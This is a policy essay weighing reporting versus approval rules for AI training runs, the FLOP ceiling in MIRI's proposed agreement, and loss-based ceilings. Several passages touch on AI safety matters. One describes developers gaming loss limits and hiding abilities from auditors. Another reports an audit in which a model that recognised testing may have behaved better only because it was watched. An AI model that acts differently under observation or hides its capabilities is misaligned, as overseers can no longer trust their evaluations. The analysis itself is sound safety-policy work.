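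The safety result is the weakest part of the study. Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, reviewed an earlier version in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*. He noted that the FDA's injury database began to include reports from hospitals, distributors and manufacturers at different times between 1991 and 1996, when many of the moves to Class I happened. A before-and-after comparison of injuries could therefore partly reflect changes in who was reporting. Rogers's current version still finds a fall in injuries after dividing them by the number of procedures, but it could match only 15 of the 56 device types in the main Class I analysis to procedures. Fiedler also doubts that the Class III results apply to other Class III devices, because the FDA chose unusual ones to downgrade.

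Neither of Rogers's explanations carries over well to AI training. The current kind of large language model is less than ten years old, so by the standard of medical devices it belongs firmly in the group where early relaxation raised the risk. Liability can deter a developer only up to the value of what it owns. A large technology company might be able to pay for $100 billion of damage, but a start-up could not, and nobody could pay for $100 trillion. Regulators can also count device injuries every year and correct a mistake, but with AI the first evidence of a mistake might be a catastrophe. The study is a better guide to the drawbacks of requiring approval. Its findings there are uncomfortable for supporters of licensing, because much of the harm is invisible, consisting of firms that never enter the market.

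### Notice that relies on a local committee

Australia has both a notification route and an approval route for clinical trials of unapproved treatments. A notification takes effect as soon as the trial's sponsor has submitted the form and paid the fee. The TGA, the national regulator of medicines and medical devices, reviews no data at that stage. It can ask for more information later, for instance about a drug's first trial in humans. The approval route is much slower. According to the TGA's *Review of the Clinical Trial Approval (CTA) Scheme*, specialists usually evaluate the safety and quality data twice, with a round of questions in between, before a senior medical officer decides.

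Under both the notification and approval routes, an ethics committee must approve every trial and the hospital or other institution must authorise it, so the notification route involves more than reporting. The committee judges the design of the trial and whether its benefits justify the risks. If it lacks the expertise to judge the product's safety, it can recommend the approval route instead. The regulator can accept notices without close review because a body outside the sponsor's control has already examined the trial. For the same reason, the safety record of notified trials can't be used to set a value for e_r, since it reflects the committees' work as much as the regulator's.

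The arrangement saves time. *Australia's Clinical Trials Sector* (2021), a report from the industry growth body MTPConnect, lists the speed and convenience of notification as an advantage over other countries for early-stage trials. The arrangement's weakness is that the sponsor makes the initial choice of route and has an incentive to prefer the faster one. The TGA suggests the approval route for devices that introduce technology or materials never evaluated in a trial in any country, but it has not yet received an approval application for any device.

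Australia removes this choice for Class 4 biologicals, a category of treatments made from human or animal cells or tissues. Sponsors must seek approval to test them unless earlier clinical use supports their safety or a comparable foreign regulator has approved an equivalent trial. An AI authority could adopt a similar rule that would be less strict than MIRI's whitelist. The first run to use an unfamiliar training method would need approval, and later runs of the same kind could start after the developer notified the authority.

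US rules on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined in the laboratory) also use both duties, but which one applies depends on the experiment. The guidelines from the NIH (2024), the main US funder of medical research, set six levels, from joint approval by the NIH director and a local biosafety committee down to exemption. The table gives examples from four levels, some taken from summaries by Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU, 2026) and the University of Richmond.

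| Duty | Examples |
|---|---|
| Approval by NIH and the local committee | Cloning the genes for extremely potent toxins |
| Approval by the local committee before work starts | Growing more than 10 litres of altered organisms; making altered influenza viruses |
| Notice to the committee as work starts | Assembling up to two-thirds of the genome of a virus that infects plants or animals |
| Exempt from the guidelines | Most work with a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* |

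Researchers can calculate in advance whether an experiment crosses the line at two-thirds of a genome, just as they can with a FLOP limit. But the genome line is much better because biologists can explain why experiments below it are safer. A virus missing a third of its genome generally can't reproduce on its own. Nobody can give a similar explanation of why a model becomes dangerous at 10^24 FLOP. The DNA rules therefore support using notice for work that experts understand well, which is a harder condition to meet in AI.

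Regulators reached that understanding gradually. NIH issued its first guidelines in 1976 but did not add the creation of genetically altered rodents to the notice level until 1998, and then only for experiments needing the lowest level of containment (Federal Register, 1998). Local committees can be stricter than the national rules. At the University of Richmond, researchers need committee approval even for exempt work, so that the committee can check their safety precautions.

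Both systems send the detailed questions to a committee close to the work. No law requires an AI developer to satisfy a similar committee before training, so a notice sent to a distant authority would have to cover the detailed questions as well.

### Whether an authority could do the work

How well either duty works also depends on the office that runs it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha et al., 2024) argues that registration is harder than it looks, because officials have to check that what developers tell them is true, and they can check some claims about a model only by auditing it in depth. The paper cites as a warning the federal database in which sponsors of American clinical trials must record their results. Almost 55% of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anybody, although late reports could bring penalties of thousands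 of dollars a day.

Neglect on that scale would greatly weaken the case for reporting in the cost model. If e_r fell from 0.3 to 0.03, a $60,000 report would be worth its cost only when the expected harm passed $2 million, ten times the earlier figure. Approval would look better than reporting at about $5 million instead of $10 million. But the lower approval threshold assumes that an office too weak to chase missing reports could still examine applications properly, which seems unlikely.

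The same paper identifies the number of models as a problem, because Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, already held more than 120,000. A FLOP threshold removes most of that problem, since Epoch AI found only a few hundred models above 10^23 FLOP. Some evidence also suggests that registration changes behaviour by itself. Guha and colleagues cite research which found that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register.

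Unlike reporting, approval requires officials to have a standard for deciding which training runs to allow. Crash tests work for cars because engineers know how people drive and how cars collide. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and it does not yet exist when a developer applies for permission to train it. Officials can judge only the training plan and the developer's security and record.

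Developers also change their plans during training, and Guha and colleagues ask how large a change should be before the developer has to apply again. The FDA has begun to deal with this in medical AI by approving a set of future changes along with the original device. MIRI's September treaty would do much the same for training runs.

Delay may be the largest drawback of requiring approval. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, down from a typical 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, but researchers found that the agency may have saved the time partly by accepting less evidence. Ten months is longer than most training runs, and a developer's method might be out of date by the end of it. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief based on the same research, says a new licensing system would also take months or years to set up.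 It warns that licensing could concentrate the market in a few rich companies and hinder useful safety research by others.

The cost of applying for approval would burden small developers most, because much of it doesn't shrink with the run. If permission cost the imagined company anything near $3 million, twelve times its budget for chips, the company would abandon the run, and the approval rule would in effect have banned a run that nobody had judged dangerous. An authority that wants to require approval across a wide band therefore needs a much cheaper procedure for the smallest runs than for the largest.

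### When a pause order can replace approval

The best reason to accept these burdens is MIRI's point that a finished model may be impossible to contain. A thief or a careless employee can copy the file, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer might also use a model only privately, in which case rules on release would never apply. Guha and colleagues report that such worries led researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere to suggest licensing development as well as release. The conditions those researchers suggested included protection against theft and a risk assessment, both of which an inspector can check before training begins.

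Supporters of reporting can reply that training is gradual. The authority learns from a report that a run has begun and can order a pause before the model is finished, so only the runs that worry somebody are delayed. The official may also make a better decision than an approver could, because the official can test a checkpoint from the half-finished run instead of relying on a plan. If pause orders raised e_r from 0.3 to 0.5 in the cost model, approval's margin over reporting in preventing harm would be only 0.1, and approval would beat reporting only if expected harm exceeded $30 million.

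Hadfield proposes a different way to stop a model after registration. Anyone buying a commercial AI service would have to check that the model was registered, much as an employer checks that a new worker may legally work in the country. The government could then quickly cut a model off from its customers by suspending its registration. Foreign developers would also have a reason to register, since they would lose the market if they didn't. But suspension would only stop sales. The developer could continue training, and the check would do nothing about a stolen copy. Hadfield leaves open whether the check should also cover a business that runs a model only for itself.

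A pause order reaches further, but only if officials can read the report, decide and get the chips stopped before the model becomes dangerous, which may happen well before the run ends. Suppose an official reads the report after 14 days, takes five days to decide and needs two more to enforce the order. A 30-day run would stop with nine days to go, but a three-day run on a larger cluster would finish before anyone read the report. The authority could close that gap by requiring three weeks' notice, but that would amount to a waiting period.

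Reporting also depends on officials being willing to pause a run, since the run will finish if they do nothing, whereas under approval doing nothing blocks it. Halting a run on which a company has already spent $20 million takes more courage than leaving an application unanswered, and the record on late clinical trial results suggests that officials often lack that courage. Companies would probably also challenge pause orders in court, and a judge who suspended an order for a month could make it useless.

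Even after a prompt order to stop a run, the developer still has the latest checkpoint, and anyone with a copy could continue training it on other machines. The order therefore has to cover saved copies as well as chips, and inspectors have to be able to find those copies.

Some dangerous runs will look ordinary on paper. Neither a report nor an application will reveal the danger, because both describe the same plan. Approval has a large advantage over reporting only where a competent reader would spot the danger and a pause order would come too late, as with a fast run on a large cluster using a method that inspectors already have reason to fear. In MIRI's band, where runs can be small and cheap, many are likely to be slow and use familiar methods, so approval would not have a large advantage for them.

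## Setting the upper edge, above which training is prohibited

An inspector will approve a dangerous run if it looks ordinary on paper. A ban stops that run anyway if the ceiling is lower than the amount of computation needed to train the dangerous model. MIRI writes that nobody knows this amount for a superintelligence or for a model that could do AI research by itself. Whoever sets the ceiling therefore has to leave a safety margin.

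### Why scaling laws don't supply a number

Developers use scaling laws to forecast a large model's loss, its error in predicting text, from experiments with small models. To forecast danger this way, a regulator would also need to know at what loss a model becomes dangerous. MIRI mentions two ways of linking loss to ability. A researcher can estimate how low the loss must fall for the model's writing to be indistinguishable from a person's, or can check how closely loss follows scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). A researcher who uses a benchmark must also show that high scores mean the model can do similar work in the real world, which MIRI calls notoriously difficult.

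A scaling law also holds only while the training method and the quality of the data stay the same. Both are improving fast, so a curve fitted to this year's experiments will overstate the computation developers need next year. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible during a halt, if the halt stopped progress on methods and data. Regulators might therefore be able to calculate a ceiling only after first enforcing a guessed one.

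### The margin at 10^24 FLOP

MIRI based its guess on existing models. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively, were both close to the frontier in 2025. MIRI did not believe that the strongest models of the time were dangerous in the sense that matters here, yet it set the ceiling at a fifth to a quarter of the compute used for these two. Scher and colleagues describe the gap as breathing room and a buffer against better methods.

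The buffer would shrink before the agreement took effect. MIRI expected that to take one or two years, and it cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. By then, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP achieved in 2025, a range that includes the training runs of both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. So although the ceiling was below those runs when MIRI proposed it, developers could probably train models about as strong without exceeding it by the time it took effect.

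The margin that matters for safety is how far the ceiling is below the smallest run that could produce a dangerous model. Grok 4, the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, has not led to a catastrophe, so the margin was at least 500-fold with the methods xAI used in mid-2025. One or two years of progress at MIRI's rate would reduce that minimum to between 55-fold and 170-fold.

Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Three more inventions of that size would use up most of a 500-fold margin, which helps explain why the agreement restricts research as well as training.

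Evidence from 2026 makes the margin look even thinner. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication. If one of the strongest used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and nobody had tried the same methods at a larger scale, the direct evidence would support only a thirtyfold margin.

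### The objection that the ceiling is too strict

If developers have already completed runs 500 times larger without a catastrophe, a ban at 10^24 FLOP seems to give up useful models for nothing. A reader of MIRI's LessWrong post also pointed out that the EU and California don't treat a model as especially risky or advanced until 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively, so officials might not take a ban at 10^24 seriously. The reader suspected that legislators had chosen those thresholds for political feasibility. MIRI agreed and said its own post had focused largely on safety.

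MIRI's main reply to the charge that its limit is too strict is that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, but has almost no idea how far away it is, should brake hard. Scher and colleagues add that stopping too late would be much harder to correct than stopping too early, because once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, governments have to control everyone who runs it. That requires more invasive rules than controlling the few who train such models. Scher and colleagues also point to treaties that set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the major naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

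The naval precedent shows that governments sometimes accept such limits, but in that case admirals knew what a battleship could do. The fog analogy gives a good reason to slow down but little support for any particular limit, because it would justify 10^23 just as well. It also leaves out what would be lost by stopping.

In practice, the difficulty of policing smaller runs helps keep the ceiling from sliding lower. Another reader thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. That is 27 hours on a single H100, which no authority could police, so the reader wanted a plan that didn't depend on policing such runs. MIRI concedes that 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 run are much easier to notice than 1,000 working on a 10^24 run, but says it gave this little weight.

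### What would justify 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27

The ceilings in the other drafts leave much smaller margins, or none.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Proposed in | Compared with the largest known run | What a supporter has to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's agreement; the 2023 treaty | 500 times smaller | Better methods could make a run hundreds of times smaller than Grok 4's dangerous |
| 10^25 | Chip-based pause, as Koopmanschap and Barten list it | 50 times smaller | Methods will improve less than fiftyfold before somebody lowers the limit |
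| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path*; Aguirre's scheme | Twice as large | Runs as large as today's are tolerable if other rules catch the dangerous ones |

A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP has become harder to defend. According to 机器之心, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on the speed of its own research. If so, a company could build ever more capable models without exceeding a tenth of the ceiling. Both drafts with this ceiling would then have to rely almost entirely on their other safeguards, including licences, required permission to use large clusters, and extra rules for capable systems.

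Supporters of a 10^25 FLOP limit can reasonably say that it would have prohibited GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10^25, and every larger training run. But they need to be more confident than MIRI that governments can stop new training methods from spreading, because their limit leaves a tenth of the margin that MIRI's does if governments fail.

People may also want a ceiling for different reasons. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, and it hopes that the danger begins some way above today's best models. It still recommends staying below the frontier because it can't tell how far above the frontier the danger begins. Somebody who worries mainly about jobs might want a limit so low that no new model ever outperforms the old ones, since even a modest improvement could put people out of work.

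### What people would give up

People could keep using every model that existed when MIRI's agreement took effect, but they would go without the better models that developers would otherwise have trained. Scher and colleagues also list costs to industry and financial markets, and the loss of America's technological lead.

Developers seldom publish the size of their training runs, so the capability of a new model trained at the ceiling can only be estimated. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would be equivalent to one of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP using the methods of August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B. The new model would then be roughly as capable as gpt-oss-120B, which can write useful software and solve hard mathematics problems. But MIRI says recent progress looks much faster than threefold a year. At tenfold a year, the same run would be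 equivalent to one of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

On the slower estimate, the ceiling would mean giving up most of the improvement since 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 149. 机器之心 reports a score of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model in December 2026. Some of the work that depends on the newest models would have to wait until the halt ended, and Scher and colleagues expect that it might last decades.

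A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would preserve much more. On the same slow estimate, a run of that size in December 2026 would be equivalent to a run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP using the methods of August 2025. That is twice GPT-4's computation, with better methods. If some of the frontier Claude models used far less than 10^26 FLOP, a 10^25 run might come fairly close to the frontier of 2026. Raising the ceiling tenfold could therefore recover much of the lost value, but it could also bring back much of the risk that MIRI wants to avoid.

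The invented figures from the earlier cost model illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose a ceiling of 10^24 instead of 10^25 blocks 50 runs a year, each worth $50 million after costs, and prior approval would otherwise have prevented 60% of the harm from them. The lower ceiling then costs $2.5 billion a year and prevents the remaining 40% of the harm. If a dangerous model would do $100 trillion of damage, the lower ceiling is worth its cost once the chance that at least one of the 50 runs produces such a model exceeds about 1 in 16,000 a year. If the damage would be $100 billion, the chance has to exceed 1 in 16.

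But $50 million may be far too low for a general-purpose model with millions of users. At $5 billion a run, the lower ceiling would be justified only if the yearly chance were at least about 1 in 160, even with $100 trillion at stake. Many people who worry about AI would put the chance higher, though many others would consider 1 in 160 absurdly high.

The ceiling on post-training would affect smaller users too. For example, a hospital group might want to adapt a large free model to its patients' records and scans in a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That run would cost between about $240,000 and $1.1 million in chip time and would be twice the legal limit, even if nobody thought the result could be dangerous.

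### Exemptions by purpose

MIRI's agreement allows exemptions that could help that hospital group. The technical body can authorise them for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and anything else that its Director-General considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes the decision. An exemption may let a developer train above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. It may also create a presumption that the technical body will approve a run in the middle band, although the article doesn't specify whether American and Chinese inspectors must still sign.

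Such an exemption is harder to enforce than a FLOP limit. Inspectors can estimate the size of a run from the chips used and the hours they ran, but they have to judge its purpose from the code and the data. The code is weak evidence, because a driving model and a chatbot can use much the same design. The data is more useful, since a developer who has only camera footage of roads is unlikely to end up with a general-purpose assistant.

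Medical training covers a much wider range. A model that only reads scans can learn from scans alone, but one that discusses symptoms with patients has to understand ordinary language, and its developer could make a good case for training on much of the internet. If the authority agreed, it would be exempting a general-purpose model because of its intended customers. It could reduce this risk by limiting the exemption to narrow kinds of data. It could also test checkpoints for unrelated skills, such as programming, since the agreement already lets the technical body request checkpoints.

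A developer may also change a model's purpose later. Suppose a company gets an exemption for a medical model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The ordinary limit on post-training would still allow it to use up to 10^23 FLOP for further changes. That is 1% of the original run, about the share that fine-tuning usually took before the use of reinforcement learning grew. Within that limit, the company would need approval only for changes of 10^22 FLOP or more.

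*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that auditors could give a model extra training to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden. A thorough test of this kind might exceed the post-training limit. If it succeeds, the auditors would have a more dangerous model than the one they received, so the exemption for safety evaluations would have to specify where they may keep it and when they must delete it.

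All three purposes attract sympathy, so a developer with a borderline project has a strong incentive to describe it as medical or safety work. The vetoes provide some protection against a Director-General who is too lenient, but they could also lead governments to trade approvals, each accepting the other's favoured companies.

### A ceiling on loss instead

A FLOP ceiling allows stronger models as methods improve. A ceiling on loss avoids part of that problem, because better pre-training methods lower the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that AI developers should adopt such a measure and use it in shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

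Perplexity is another way to express a model's loss. For each token in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4 and a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Lower values of either measure mean better prediction.

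OpenAI measured 13 models on a sample of its own code kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss on this sample had been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast as between 2022 and 2025. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

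机器之心 reports that OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. At the recent pace, the company would enter Pachocki's range within roughly two and a half to four months. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit and stay above it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI staff have said the idea isn't yet a specific proposal.

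Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss figures and three objections. His first objection was that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. As evidence, he cited the published losses of OpenAI's own models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
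| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. (The two companies' losses aren't comparable, because each company used its own data and units.) According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability but not its maximum. This is a serious defect in a safety ceiling, because the ceiling is meant to limit maximum capability.

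Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the improvement in capability scores sped up much less. A regulator therefore can't assume that a given drop in loss always brings the same gain in capability.

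Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could game the limit by making its model's loss look worse than it is. It could change how training winds down, add other training goals, or avoid familiarizing the model with the format of the test data. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing by the deception. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude but worry about subtler versions.

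Differences between companies also make losses hard to compare, even when no one is manipulating them. Anthropic's models break text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict and the loss per token is lower. Davidmanheim warns that a simple comparison would make Anthropic look much closer to a common limit than it is. A shared test set could fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build one fairly easily.

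The third objection is that limiting pre-training but not reinforcement learning would lead companies to train smaller base models and apply more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of separate reinforcement learning exercises, and a mistake in how one of them rewards the model can teach it bad behaviour. In an automated audit of four models, the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan rightly calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because of the audit.

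Larsen and colleagues accept many of the criticisms but still think a loss limit would be better than nothing. They would prefer one that also slowed research, because developers would otherwise keep discovering better methods and could catch up quickly once the limit ended or somebody broke it. A FLOP ceiling has the same problem unless research is restricted, as it is in MIRI's agreement. But if the ceiling counts all training, it gives companies no reason to move computation from pre-training into reinforcement learning.

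Neither kind of ceiling shows where danger begins. Mowshowitz quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Which limits work before a run begins

A developer can calculate a run's FLOP before training but can only forecast its loss. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for predicting a model's strength after pre-training, and a company that has tested its method at small scale may predict the loss quite well. But the authority would have to trust the company's own experiments, and there might be few of them to check if the method were new. Small errors in the forecast would also matter. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model was only 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, so an error of 0.01 would be about a third of the gap between them.

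Loss works better as a rule for stopping a run. Inspectors could test each checkpoint and halt training when the model reached the limit, before reinforcement learning started. Pachocki's supporters can fairly count this as an advantage over capability tests, which come later. But a developer can delay the final stage of pre-training, when the loss often drops quickly, and finish it with little compute after the inspectors have gone. Inspectors would therefore need to track the saved checkpoints.

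Kaplan prefers to judge the finished model. He would combine a capability score with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also put outside evaluators inside the companies. These measures reflect the effects of reinforcement learning and are harder to fake, because a company that deliberately lowers its capability score has to sell a worse product or lie. But none of them can stop a developer from training a dangerous model. A ban that has to work in advance still depends on FLOP, the only measure considered here that an authority can calculate from a training plan.

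An authority could also restrict how much computation goes into research, which would set a limit in advance without guessing where danger begins. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move computation from research on capabilities to uses such as serving customers and safety work. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computation from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They consider this delay too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more lasting regime in place.

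## Setting the lower edge, where reporting begins

Officials can enforce a ceiling more easily if they already know who is training models somewhat below it. Lowering the reporting threshold gives them more reports to read, but it also lets them notice earlier when a developer is approaching the ceiling. Setting this threshold wrongly does less harm than setting the ceiling wrongly, because an unnecessary report only wastes some money and a missing one usually only delays a warning.

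### How many models lie above each size

The fullest public counts have grown quickly. In April 2024 Epoch AI knew of 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and suspected another 86. By that October, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 known and 94 unconfirmed models. The figure of at least 324, given earlier, dates from May 2025. Over the 14 months from April 2024, the total, including unconfirmed models, rose by 157, or about 135 a year. An authority would receive reports only on new runs, so the yearly figure is a better guide to its workload than the total, although it includes some older models that Epoch had only just found.

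Far fewer models lie above the higher limits. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, and could not rule out 22 more. Two of the 33, Grok-3 and (on a speculative estimate) Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26, and Grok 4 brings that total to three. The best estimate of the number above 10^24, from Scher and colleagues, is 50 to 100 models.

Nobody seems to have counted the models above 10^22, where MIRI's middle band begins. Lowering the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 multiplies the count by three to six. If lowering it to 10^22 did the same, the count would be roughly 1,000 to 2,000 models. This extrapolation would include many models that no public list contains, since Epoch's database holds just over 3,700 models of every size.

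All these counts are about 18 months old, and the true numbers are certainly higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

Public data are also incomplete. Epoch's researchers look for models in code repositories, leaderboards, company announcements and Chinese-language sources, but they may have missed secretive ones, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), which republishes the results. Some models appear only months after training ended, which is too late for an authority to intervene. Small models attract less attention than large ones, so counts at lower thresholds are the least complete. Only 156 of the 324 models above 10^23 were prominent enough for Epoch's main list of notable models.

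Even for famous models, the amount of training computation is often a guess. When a developer doesn't disclose it, Epoch may estimate it from benchmark scores. Epoch tested this method on models whose training computation was known and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. A developer that had to report would give the actual number, which is a modest argument for requiring reports.

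Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later versions as one entry, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from V3. A law that required a separate report for each large round of post-training would produce more reports than these counts suggest.

### What the reports would cost

The US Commerce Department estimated the burden of such reports when it proposed a rule to carry out President Biden's executive order (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have covered runs above 10^26 FLOP and very large computing clusters. Companies would have emailed the department every quarter about the runs they planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

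The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them large and rich, and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that comes to about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time. The trade association CCIA (2024) replied that quarterly reports were too heavy a burden and that the department hadn't justified asking so often. It wanted reports once or twice a year, and 60 days to answer questions. It also warned that the department would struggle to review so much information quickly. These objections were to a rule expected to cover at most 15 companies, and reducing the reporting threshold could bring in hundreds.

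At an assumed $150 an hour, 333 hours cost $50,000. Adding $10,000 for officials' time gives $60,000, the figure used in the earlier cost model. The table applies this figure to every model in the counts above, assuming one report per model. The last column compares the cost of a report with the cost of chip time for a run at the edge.

| Lower edge (FLOP) | Known models by mid-2025 | Total cost of reports | Report as a share of the run's chip cost |
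|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3 | $180,000 | 0.01–0.05% |
| 10^25 | 33–55 | $2–3.3 million | 0.1–0.5% |
| 10^24 | 50–100 | $3–6 million | 1–5% |
| 10^23 | At least 324 | At least $19 million | 11–50% |
| 10^22 | Perhaps 1,000–2,000 | $60–120 million | 107–500% |

The totals are modest. They cover several years of models, and with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP the yearly cost would be about $8 million. Even the largest total is no more than the cost of chip time for one run of 10^26 FLOP.

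The last column is more of a problem. At 10^22 FLOP, a report as long as the Commerce Department's would cost more than the run it described, and many small developers would stay below the edge or give up. A short form that cost $1,000 would add only 2 to 8% to the cost of the run. An authority should therefore not combine a low edge with a long report.

The counts also leave out experiments, which could far outnumber the other runs if the edge is low. Suppose a large company has 100,000 H100s working at 35% of peak speed and sets aside a tenth of them for experiments of 10^22 FLOP each. It could complete about 30 a day, or 11,000 a year. At $60,000 a report, reporting them would cost the company about $650 million a year. If the same chips ran experiments of 10^25 FLOP, the company would finish about 11 a year. A low edge therefore places most of the reporting on the largest developers,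 although people usually worry about the burden on small ones. MIRI's agreement would have less of this problem because it restricts much of the research that uses such experiments.

### Why MIRI chose 10^22

MIRI didn't want people to break the rules by accident. A developer who rents thousands of chips knows roughly how much computation it is using, but a student or hobbyist may not. MIRI also wanted to avoid interfering with computing unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s. That many chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own them.

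That calculation assumes the chips work at full speed. At the more realistic 15 to 35% used earlier, the run would take three to seven weeks, so the edge is even harder to cross by accident than MIRI suggests. A hobbyist with a single H100 would need about 11 months. Someone who rents the chips could cross it much sooner, but would pay at least $12,000.

Models of that size have also seemed harmless so far. Scher and colleagues add that this could change if research continues despite the agreement's ban on it. MIRI is therefore betting not only on the ceiling, but also that illicit improvements in methods won't be large enough to let somebody build a superintelligence with a run too small to report.

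The reports would help the authority judge whether that bet was still good. Suppose one year a developer needs 10^23 FLOP to reach a certain score on a set of tests, and the next year another developer reaches the same score with 3 × 10^22. Training methods have become about three times as efficient, so the ceiling now permits stronger models than before. MIRI's agreement lets inspectors obtain and evaluate the finished models from this band, so the authority could make this comparison itself and adjust the limits.

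Lowering the edge gives the authority more runs to compare and lets it notice improvements while they are still confined to small models. But officials could get some of this information without reports by downloading and testing the many models that developers release freely, as long as they knew how much computation had gone into them. Reports add the most information when a developer keeps a model private, but such a developer may also have the strongest reason not to file.

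The other benefit is that officials would have more time to visit a developer, check its security and find out what it was planning. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A developer whose runs grew at that rate would need almost three years to get from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. If reporting began at 10^23, the authority would have about 17 months.

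However, developers do not have to grow gradually. A newcomer with 1,000 H100s could go straight to a run of 10^24 FLOP and finish it in about a month. Most developers test a method on small models before spending heavily on a large one, so even a newcomer would probably cross a low edge before the large run, but perhaps only a few weeks before.

The lower edge also has to fit the hardware rules. MIRI's agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and such a cluster can complete a reportable run within weeks, so the authority would depend largely on developers to report these runs honestly. By contrast, the largest cluster exempt from the hardware rules in *A Narrow Path*, as Koopmanschap and Barten list them, would need more than three years at full speed to reach that plan's lower edge of 10^25 FLOP. Almost every developer with a run to report would therefore be using hardware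 the authority already knew about.

### The dispute over 10^25

People who mainly want to examine the strongest models prefer a much higher edge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* defends 10^26 FLOP by arguing that only a few companies can train at that size, and only once or twice a year. The reporting burden would therefore be small, and governments could raise the threshold over time to keep it small. The paper also suggests that governments could make access to the newest chips conditional on taking part, so companies would gain something from reporting.

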